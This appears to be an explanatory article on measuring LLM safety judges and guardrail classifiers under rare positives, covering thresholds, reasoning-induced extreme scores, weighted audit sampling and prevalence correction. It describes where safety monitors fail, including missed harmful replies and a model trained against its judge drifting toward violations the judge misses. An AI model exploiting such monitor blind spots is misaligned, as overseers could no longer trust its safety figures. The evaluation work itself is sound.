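False alarms do the most harm when the system acts on them automatically. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) tested a guard model that scores a chatbot's answer after every sentence and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. The guard stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished, typically 7% of the way in, but it also stopped 28.5% of harmless answers. If 1% of answers were harmful, it would stop about 30 harmless answers for every harmful one. Scoring after every sentence probably adds to the false alarms, because a long harmless answer is scored many times and a single score above the threshold stops it.

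*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes a language-model judge that screens prompts to Singapore's public-service chatbots for attacks. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence of low, medium or high, which the system converts into one of six scores from 0 to 1. Each team can then choose a score threshold that suits its tolerance for risk.

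In a test where 17% of prompts were attacks, the deployed model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, had a sensitivity of 87% and a precision of 82%. Those figures imply about 30 false alarms among 770 harmless prompts, or 3.9%. If only 1% of prompts were attacks, precision would fall to 18% at the same error rates. Precision in actual use may be higher, because the researchers deliberately included harmless prompts that resemble attacks in the test.

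When a flag only sends a conversation to a reviewer, a false alarm takes just a few minutes to check, so a lower threshold makes sense. How low it can go depends on how many conversations the reviewers have time to read. A team that can read about 300 of every 100,000 conversations could keep up with the flags in the first row of the table but not those in the second.

A developer can also use two thresholds. If wrongly blocking a reply is as bad as missing a harmful one, and an unnecessary review is a twentieth as bad, then under the cost rule the developer would block replies with more than a 50% chance of being harmful and review those between 4.8% and 50%. Na found that when a guard referred the least confident half of its cases elsewhere, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Referring half of all traffic would overwhelm most human teams, but a slower model could review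 some of it.

A system that only estimates how often a problem occurs can tolerate wrong verdicts on individual conversations, but its error rates must be known and stable. If it flags a share *y* of conversations, rearranging the formula that Collot and colleagues use for reported violation rates gives an estimated prevalence of

(*y* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the worked example, 1.079% of conversations are flagged, and the formula correctly gives a prevalence of 0.1%. If the false positive rate were actually 0.9% but the developer believed it was 1%, the classifier would flag 0.979% of conversations, and the estimated prevalence would be slightly below zero. When a problem is rare, a small error in the false positive rate can be larger than the prevalence itself.

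Changing the judge can cause a much larger error. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses judges to check its products' replies. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that a vendor's upgrade to one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to spend time confirming that the replies had not become worse.

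### Twenty-one evaluators in a school product

MagicSchool uses 21 of these evaluators. Each is a judge model with a rubric for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis or cutting a reply short. Analysts read the flags to decide whether the product needs changes, while a separate system sends urgent alerts to teachers. A false alarm from an evaluator therefore wastes an analyst's time but doesn't interrupt a student. Over six months the evaluators raised 140,000 flags, and a second judge model agreed with only 6% of them.

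The team made three changes:

- It ran 16 of the evaluators three to five times on each reply, and counted a failure only if every run found one.
- It chose the judge model separately for each evaluator, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.
- It rewrote most of the rubrics to require stronger evidence of a failure. The old rubric for excessive praise failed a reply for three flattering phrases close together. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must visibly crowd out the teaching.

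The team compared the old and new evaluators on replies to 2,482 invented requests. The old evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct (0.6%). The new ones raised 88, of which 43 were correct (49%).

False alarms clearly fell a great deal, but the precision figures should be read with caution. Thirty of the 43 correct flags were for malformed or truncated replies. Of the other 58 flags, only 13 were right (22%). The team also adjusted the evaluators using the same 2,482 replies, so precision on new replies could be lower.

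Surprisingly, the new evaluators made far fewer flags than the old ones, but 43 of them were correct, up from 24. Both sets of evaluators judged the same replies, so either the old ones missed some failures or the team wrongly dismissed some of their flags. The team checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but checked all the new ones by hand.

The team didn't test each change separately across all the evaluators. In an early trial on three evaluators, requiring three runs to agree cut flags by about 40%, so random variation between runs explained less than half of the flags. Rohlfs and colleagues believe the new rubrics made the most difference.

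#### Severe cases and subtle ones

The team invented 570 severe cases to check that the evaluators still caught serious failures. In one, a student mentions thoughts of self-harm in an essay and the chatbot comments only on the writing. The new evaluators caught all 570, while the old ones had caught between 73% and 100%, depending on the type of failure.

This result is weak evidence of sensitivity to subtle cases, because the team designed every case to be unmistakable and dropped any that seemed borderline. It also kept a case only if several judge models agreed that it was a failure, which removed cases that such models tend to miss. For the most critical evaluators, it accepted only settings that caught every severe case.

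In one of the less obvious cases in the larger test set, a student in the middle of a conversation about schoolwork wrote "i wrote a note last night" and added that they hadn't done anything with it. The chatbot didn't respond to the disclosure. Some versions of the student-safety evaluator passed this reply, and the team rejected them for it.

Requiring every run to flag a case makes subtle cases harder to catch. If a single run flags a case with probability *q*, then *k* independent runs all flag it with probability *qᵏ*. With five runs, a clear case that each run flags 98% of the time still has a 90% chance of being flagged, but a subtle case that each run flags 60% of the time has only an 8% chance. Adding a run can turn a flag into a pass but never the reverse, so the rule is biased towards "no problem". The minority veto for programming feedback has the opposite bias, since it needs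 only four rejections out of 14.

The rule removes false alarms that occur in only some runs, but not mistakes that the judge makes every time. Rohlfs and colleagues keep split votes in a separate, lower-priority list and say the rule would be unsuitable for front-line moderation.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Many judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Reasoning's Razor*, an Apple study from October 2025, tested how this affects a judge that must raise very few false alarms. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 127,000 safety examples and tested several other models zero-shot. They used the probability of "Unsafe" as the score and raised the threshold until the judge flagged at most 1% of safe items. The table gives averages over nine safety datasets, with accuracy measured at the default threshold of 0.5.

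| | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Unsafe items found at 1% false positives, direct | Same, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | 80.0% | 77.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, zero-shot | 79.4% | 81.9% | 32.6% | 30.4% |
| QwQ-32B, zero-shot | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| K2-Think, zero-shot | 81.7% | 82.4% | 39.8% | 16.1% |
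| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), zero-shot | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |

Reasoning raised the fine-tuned judge's accuracy but cut its sensitivity at the strict threshold by about two-thirds. Sensitivity also fell sharply for the three models that their developers had trained to reason, but only slightly for the two ordinary zero-shot models. The accuracy gain was less consistent than the loss of sensitivity, because two of the six judges became less accurate.

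The fine-tuned judge was more accurate, but its false positive rate was 15.3%. At that setting and a prevalence of 0.1%, only about one flag in 200 would be correct.

Accuracy and sensitivity also moved in opposite directions after fine-tuning. Without reasoning, fine-tuning lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 80.0% to 76.9% but raised its sensitivity at the strict threshold from 31.8% to 40.0%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that training had made the judge worse.

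#### Why the scores become extreme

Without reasoning, the fine-tuned judge gave many items scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and its mistakes often fell in that range. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for items it got wrong. In one example, the judge's probability that a safe message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned.

Suppose the reasoning wrongly ends in "unsafe" for 50 of 1,000 safe items, and all 50 score close to 1. To flag no more than 10 of them, the developer must set the threshold extremely high. Most of the truly unsafe items also score close to 1, so the threshold excludes many of them too. If the 50 mistakes had scored around 0.6, a threshold of 0.7 would have removed them and kept most of the correct flags.

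*Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of how judges choose among several verdicts, offers a likely explanation. Once a judge has reached a conclusion in its written reasoning, the verdict token copies it. The token's probability then reflects how clearly the reasoning ended and no longer reflects any earlier doubt.

The Apple researchers also averaged the scores of many false alarms and found that the average rose steadily during reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had selected items whose scores ended above the threshold. Reasoning also corrects many mistakes. Zero-shot Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items without reasoning. Reasoning cleared 705 of them and added 63 new false alarms.

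#### Combining the two modes

A developer can run the judge with and without reasoning and average the two scores. The scores without reasoning then help separate items that reasoning puts close to 1, which restores some of the ranking lost with reasoning. The clearest gain was in detecting answers about Covid-19 that their source documents didn't support. At a 1% false positive rate, QwQ-32B found 26.6% of these answers without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the average.

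For safety, averaging mostly preserved the better result of each mode. Qwen2.5-14B kept almost all of its accuracy with reasoning (81.8%) and found slightly more unsafe items than it did when judging directly (33.9%). Qwen2.5-32B also kept its accuracy, but found 33.0% of unsafe items, compared with 36.1% when judging directly. Averaging requires running the judge twice, once with the slow reasoning step.

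Telling the judge to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain also helped. When QwQ-32B reasoned before answering, this instruction raised its sensitivity on one dataset, ToxicChat, from 21.5% to 40.1% at the strict threshold. Answering directly, without reasoning, still worked better overall.

Asking the judge to state its confidence as a number worked poorly. QwQ-32B found 15.5% of unsafe items this way with reasoning and 10.0% without, and none on several datasets. Judges tend to reuse a few numbers, so many items tie. If more than 1% of safe items share the highest score, no threshold can flag the unsafe items with that score without also flagging those safe items. The six-point scale in Singapore has the same limitation.

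Reasoning isn't the only cause of extreme scores. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), which tests models that check an AI agent's stored memories, found that Gemma and Llama gave almost all-or-nothing verdicts. It recommends recording the log-odds, because two probabilities that both round to 1 can still have different log-odds. This is useful only if those differences help identify the positive items.

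### Later tests of reasoning judges

Two later studies by the same researcher also found that reasoning guards do badly at strict thresholds. One of them, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), compared a guard that reasons with a smaller classifier that only outputs labels. At a 1% false positive rate, the reasoning guard found 10.1% of harmful items and the smaller classifier found 44.8%. The two had different designs, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. When Na trained the same Llama model with and without reasoning, both versions had an F1 score of about 81.4, but that comparison didn't include the 1% false positive rate.

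Na's study of guards for text and images found that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1. At a 1% false positive rate, the guard kept only about a tenth of its sensitivity.

These guards are small, and none of the tests at a 1% false positive rate covers the leading models of 2026. Studies of newer judges report other measures, and their results conflict. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a 20-billion-parameter safety model at three levels of reasoning effort. The model's average F1 was 91.2 at low effort, 90.6 at medium and 82.8 at high, while the time per item rose from 8 to 63 seconds. In *GMP* (2026), a benchmark of content moderation under changing rules, reasoning lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's F1 from 0.57 to 0.47.

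More reasoning improved accuracy on other tasks. *OSReward* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a computer-using agent had completed its task, and GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 89.0% to 90.4% with more reasoning. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) found a much larger benefit for two Qwen models that audited other models' work. Reasoning cut an error rate called FAR (probably the false acceptance rate) from 18.5% to 6.3% for one and from 23.2% to 5.9% for the other.

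None of these results predicts how a judge will perform at a 1% false positive rate. In the Apple study, reasoning raised the fine-tuned judge's accuracy by nearly four points but cut most of its sensitivity at that rate. A developer who needs very few false alarms should compare the judge with and without reasoning at the false positive rate the system will use.

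## Checking for missed cases when positives are few

Reviewers usually read only the items that a classifier flags, so they can find its false alarms but not the cases it missed. In the main part of the Ash audit, for instance, clinicians read only conversations that the judge had flagged and could not have found any cases it missed.

When the collection is small, reviewers can find missed cases by reading everything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports a full human review of 100 test conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated pass/fail check had passed all 100, but the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, many of them in how the agent tracked the cart or handled a customer's "confirm".

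In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But the check responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. It did not use the judge's notes, so lowering the judge's threshold would have made no difference. Full review becomes impractical, though, when only one conversation in a thousand contains a problem.

### How many positives are enough

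A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of sensitivity, but only the positive cases in it count towards that estimate. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the sensitivity of a classifier that finds 80% of the positives in a sample and of one that finds them all. The last column gives the average number of random conversations that people would have to read to find each row's number of positives at a prevalence of 1%.

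| Positives in the sample | Interval if it finds 80% | Interval if it finds all | Conversations to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% to 99% | 48% to 100% | 500 |
| 20 | 56% to 94% | 83% to 100% | 2,000 |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 96% to 100% | 10,000 |

If a sample has only five positives and the classifier finds four, the share of cases it misses in general could be anywhere from near zero to more than half. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the number of items to read would be ten times that in the last column.

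Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They used language models to scan records of AI agents' test runs for flaws in the tests, such as an answer left where the agent could find it. They wanted about 100 confirmed positives, which at 10% prevalence would have meant screening about 1,000 records by hand. They deliberately picked many records that the scanners had flagged, but still confirmed fewer positives than they wanted. GPT-5.4's estimated sensitivity to broken tools was 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%.

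### Sampling by the judge's own verdict

Sampling flagged items at a higher rate than unflagged ones saves reading time, but it distorts the estimate of sensitivity unless the auditor corrects for it. An audit of GPT-4o-mini shows how large the distortion can be. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests and used GPT-4o-mini to count the harmful replies that remained. To check its accuracy, they took 100 replies it had classified as unsafe and 100 it had classified as safe. Two of the researchers labelled all 200 without seeing its classifications.

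The judge's labels matched the human labels on 186 replies (93%), and 13 of its 14 errors were misses. The raw counts give a sensitivity of 99 out of 112, or 88%. But the researchers chose the sample so that half of its replies were flagged ones.

Suppose the judge flagged 10% of all replies, which is plausible for the paper's best-trained models because it flagged 9.9% of their replies on average. Of 1,000 replies, 100 would then be flagged and 900 unflagged. Each flagged reply that was reviewed represents only itself, while each unflagged reply that was reviewed represents nine unflagged replies.

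| | Sample of 200 | Scaled to 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 99 | 99 |
| Harmful and missed | 13 | 117 |
| Safe but flagged | 1 | 1 |
| Safe and unflagged | 87 | 783 |
| Agreement | 93% | 88% |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 46% |
| Precision | 99% | 99% |

On these figures, the judge misses more than half of the harmful replies. The estimate is rough because it rests on 13 misses among 100 unflagged replies. The true share of unflagged replies that are harmful could be from 7% to 21%, which would put sensitivity between about 34% and 61%.

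The 46% sensitivity estimate also assumes that the 13% applies to the best-trained models. The audit mixed their replies with those of models that had no safety training, and GPT-4o-mini labeled about 85% of the latter harmful. If most of the misses came from the models without safety training, sensitivity on the best-trained models would be higher.

The data do not firmly support Kumar and colleagues' conclusions that their harmful-reply rates are mild underestimates and that the real advantage of their training method is, if anything, larger than reported. In the scaled table, 21.6% of replies are harmful, more than twice the 10% that the judge flags. If 13% of unflagged replies were harmful under both training methods, the method's advantage over standard training would shrink from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. It would grow only if the judge's sensitivity were the same for both kinds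 of model. Counting the 13 misses separately for each training method would help show which assumption is closer to the truth.

Precision is the same in both columns because it depends only on flagged replies. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), which also sampled by the judge's verdict, reports precision and recall instead of accuracy for this reason. The reason holds for precision, but unless recall is weighted, it depends on the sampling just as accuracy does.

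### Sampling suspicious items more often

When problems are very rare, weighting by verdict alone gives erratic estimates of sensitivity. The earlier classifier flagged 1,079 of 100,000 conversations and found 80 of the 100 problems, so its true sensitivity is 80%. If an auditor reads every flagged conversation and 500 of the 98,921 unflagged ones, each of those 500 stands for about 198. The auditor has a 90% chance of finding none of the 20 missed cases, which would give an estimated sensitivity of 100%. Finding one would lower the estimate to 80 / (80 + 198), or 29%.

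A better plan is importance-weighted sampling, which means reading more of the unflagged items that look suspicious and fewer of the rest. Each item's weight is one divided by its chance of selection, so an item with a one-in-500 chance stands for 500 items. Every item needs some chance of selection, or whole kinds of missed case will drop out of the estimate.

The money-laundering benchmark *AMLworld-Compact* applies the method to false alarms. The full test set for one of its two datasets has 1,015,669 transactions, of which 1,251 are illicit. The benchmark keeps all the illicit transactions but only 2,502 of the legitimate ones. Of these, 363 are transactions that other classifiers rated most suspicious, and each has a weight of one. The other 2,139 come from three groups, sorted by how uncertain those classifiers were, and represent about 474 transactions each on average.

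A program that flagged everything would have a precision of 33.3% on the reduced set but 0.123% after weighting, the same as on the full test. Seven language models had a weighted precision between 0.94 and 1.03 times that 0.123%, so their flags were about as informative as random ones, although their unweighted precision of 32% to 34% looks respectable.

To test the sampling, the researchers also used one type of classifier to select the suspicious transactions and then estimated the F1 score of another type, repeating the draw 500 times. The typical error was at most 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 when they picked legitimate transactions at random. Even so, the confidence intervals were 27 to 55 points wide on average, because a few false alarms on heavily weighted transactions could have changed the result.

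Sensitivity can be calculated exactly in this benchmark because the data are synthetic and every transaction's label is known. An auditor of live conversations can't make sure a sample includes every positive case, because the audit is meant to find them. A risk score from another model can guide the search, but cases that both models rate as harmless will still be hard to find.

### When a sample contains no misses

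If reviewers find no failures in a random sample of *n* items, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Stamatis and colleagues applied it to their 600 random Ash conversations. They counted a failure when a user showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-injury but received no crisis resources. Clinicians found no failures, which puts the rate below 0.5%.

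The 0.5% bound applies to all conversations, not only those in which a user was at risk. If only 0.5% of conversations contain the problem, every one of them could be missed without exceeding the bound. In this sample, users were at risk in six conversations (1%), and all six users received resources. Those six successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 46% among users at risk. To lower that limit to 5%, clinicians would need about 60 such conversations without a failure, or roughly 6,000 random ones at this prevalence.

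The researchers also estimate that the full 20,000 conversations contained between 3 and 5.5 failures. They divided the three known failures by the judge's sensitivity, using 100% for the low estimate and 54.1%, the lower end of its interval, for the high one. This assumes that the chatbot failed no more often in conversations the judge missed than in those it caught. That may not hold, because an oblique remark could easily mislead both the chatbot and the judge. The random sample alone is consistent with as many as 100 failures.

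Stamatis and colleagues also checked 318 conversations that the judge had flagged in only one or two of its four runs. They found no failures, which puts an upper bound of 0.94% on the failure rate in that group. Checking conversations just below a threshold is sensible, but cases in unusual language may fall far below it. For example, one Ash user had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm. When the user later used only the code, the product's safety classifier did not trigger, though the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources.

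The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every flaw they read. Mohl and colleagues allow for missed flaws by dividing by the reviewer's sensitivity. To rule out a flaw rate above 5%, a perfect reviewer needs 60 clean records, one who catches 80% of flaws needs 75, and a scanner that catches half needs 120.

### What inserted violations can show

Some problems don't occur even once in a test set. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on simulated therapy sessions that trained therapists had labelled for four kinds of unsafe behaviour.

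| The simulated therapist | Found | Missed | False alarms | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandled a risk of self-harm or harm to others | 21 | 5 | 31 | 81% (61% to 93%) |
| Failed to address abuse | 2 | 0 | 5 | 100% (16% to 100%) |
| Failed to address trouble with daily functioning | 38 | 5 | 32 | 88% (75% to 96%) |
| Gave medical advice | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

For self-harm, the judge flagged twice as many sessions as contained the problem. It flagged 44% of the sessions without self-harm and still missed five sessions with it. The paper's headline recall of 0.90 is the unweighted average of the first three rows, so the two abuse cases count as much as the 43 cases in the third row.

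None of the 97 sessions contained medical advice. The judge correctly flagged none of them, but so would a program that never flags anything. Huang and colleagues therefore inserted a line of medical advice, such as a recommendation to take a named drug at a specific dose, into each of 30 sessions. The judge flagged all 30 altered sessions and none of the originals.

This shows that the judge can apply the label and find a plain example in a full session. It doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the judge "reliably detects" such violations, because the inserted lines came from a pool of templates and a real lapse might be less obvious, such as a vague hint that a patient could manage without their tablets. The same limit applies to the severe cases that MagicSchool invented for its evaluators.

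Such a test also needs the unaltered originals, because recall alone doesn't show whether a judge detected the faults or would have flagged the records anyway. *trajectory-judge* (2026) inserted 200 faults into records of AI agents' work without changing the agents' final replies. One judge read only the final reply, so its input was identical with and without the fault. Its recall still ranged from 34% to 76%, depending on the type of fault, because it also objected to many of the fault-free replies. Another judge, which used the same model but read every step, flagged all 200 faults and none of 100 clean records.

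### Correcting a reported problem rate

Developers often use a judge to report how common a problem is, and its errors distort that figure. Judge A from the earlier example has a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 99.8%. If 3% of conversations contain a problem, it reports

0.20 × 3% + 0.002 × 97% = 0.8%

Judge B, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96.3%, flags 6% of the same conversations. A reader comparing the two rates might think the problem had become more than seven times as common.

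The earlier formula from Rogan and Gladen (1978), (*y* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*), estimates the true rate *π* from the reported rate *y*. For Judge A it gives (0.794% − 0.2%) / (20% − 0.2%), or 3%. Judge B's figures also give 3%.

In practice, *s* and *f* come from a limited number of human labels. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive the variance of the corrected rate:

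[*y*(1 − *y*)/*n* + (1 − *π*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *π*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*)²

Here *n* is the number of items the judge has labelled, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of human-labelled negative and positive cases. Suppose Judge A reviews 100,000 conversations and people label a random 1,000 of them, of which 30 are positive. The corrected rate is 3%, give or take about 2.6 percentage points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give 3%, give or take 1.1 points, so in this case using Judge A makes the estimate less precise. Judge B's margin is 1.6 points, which is also wider than the margin from the human labels alone.

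The correction is more useful when a developer can reuse one set of human labels for many models or months, but reuse requires the judge's error rates to stay the same. Training a model against the judge can change them. Huang and colleagues used their judge's scores to train a therapy model. Before training, the model's rate of safety violations was 38% according to both the judge and the human raters. Afterwards it was 13% according to the judge and 20% according to the human raters. The human ratings appear to cover only about 20 sessions for each version, so this gap may be due to chance, but such training does favour any violation that the judge misses.

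The correction becomes unstable when *s* − *f*, which is Youden's J, is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns. GPT-4o had a J of about 0.02 on unethical counselling with the bare prompt, so the formula would multiply any error in the reported rate by about 50. If a judge never flags anything, J is zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This happened with the ordering agent's automated check, which flagged none of the 100 conversations.

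When a problem is rare, the corrected rate can be unreliable even if J is large. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model had a sensitivity of 87% and a false positive rate of 3.2%. Any reported rate below 3.2% would give a negative corrected rate, which the researchers replace with zero. Since the 3.2% comes from three errors in 94 pairs, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. If a judge with the same test results flagged a safety problem in 4% of conversations, every flag could be a false positive.

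The sensitivity in the formula must also come from a properly weighted sample. With the raw figures from GPT-4o-mini's audit, the formula changes a reported 10% to 10.2%, but with the scaled counts it gives 21.6%.

### When experts disagree about what is positive

All these methods rely on the human labels being correct. Mishra and colleagues' two annotators often disagreed about which replies were harmful, and specialists can disagree even more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies to mental-health questions on eight criteria. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some were consistently harsher than others, so averaging more ratings would not settle which standard is right.

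Clinicians seem to agree more often about what a user has said than about how a chatbot should respond. In the Ash audit, where their main task was to recognise signs of suicidal thinking or self-injury, clinicians agreed on 332 of 343 conversations (97%). When OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's replies as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Agreement about replies can be higher, though. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found that a judge's ratings of chatbots' safety aligned well with those of experienced clinicians who had followed a rigorous coding process.

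Disputed labels matter most among unflagged items, because those items carry large weights. If a stricter definition of harm reclassified 5 of GPT-4o-mini's 13 misses as safe, its scaled sensitivity would rise from 46% to 58%, even though only 5 of the 200 labels had changed.

When problems are rare, even a few reviewer errors can make a good judge appear to miss many cases. Suppose 5 of 1,000 conversations contain a problem, and a reviewer recognises all five but also wrongly marks 0.5% of the harmless ones, which is about five more. A perfect judge would flag only the five real cases, so its measured sensitivity would be about 50%. Having a second reader check every apparent miss would catch many of these errors. Where the readers still disagree, a developer can report sensitivity under each reader's standard.
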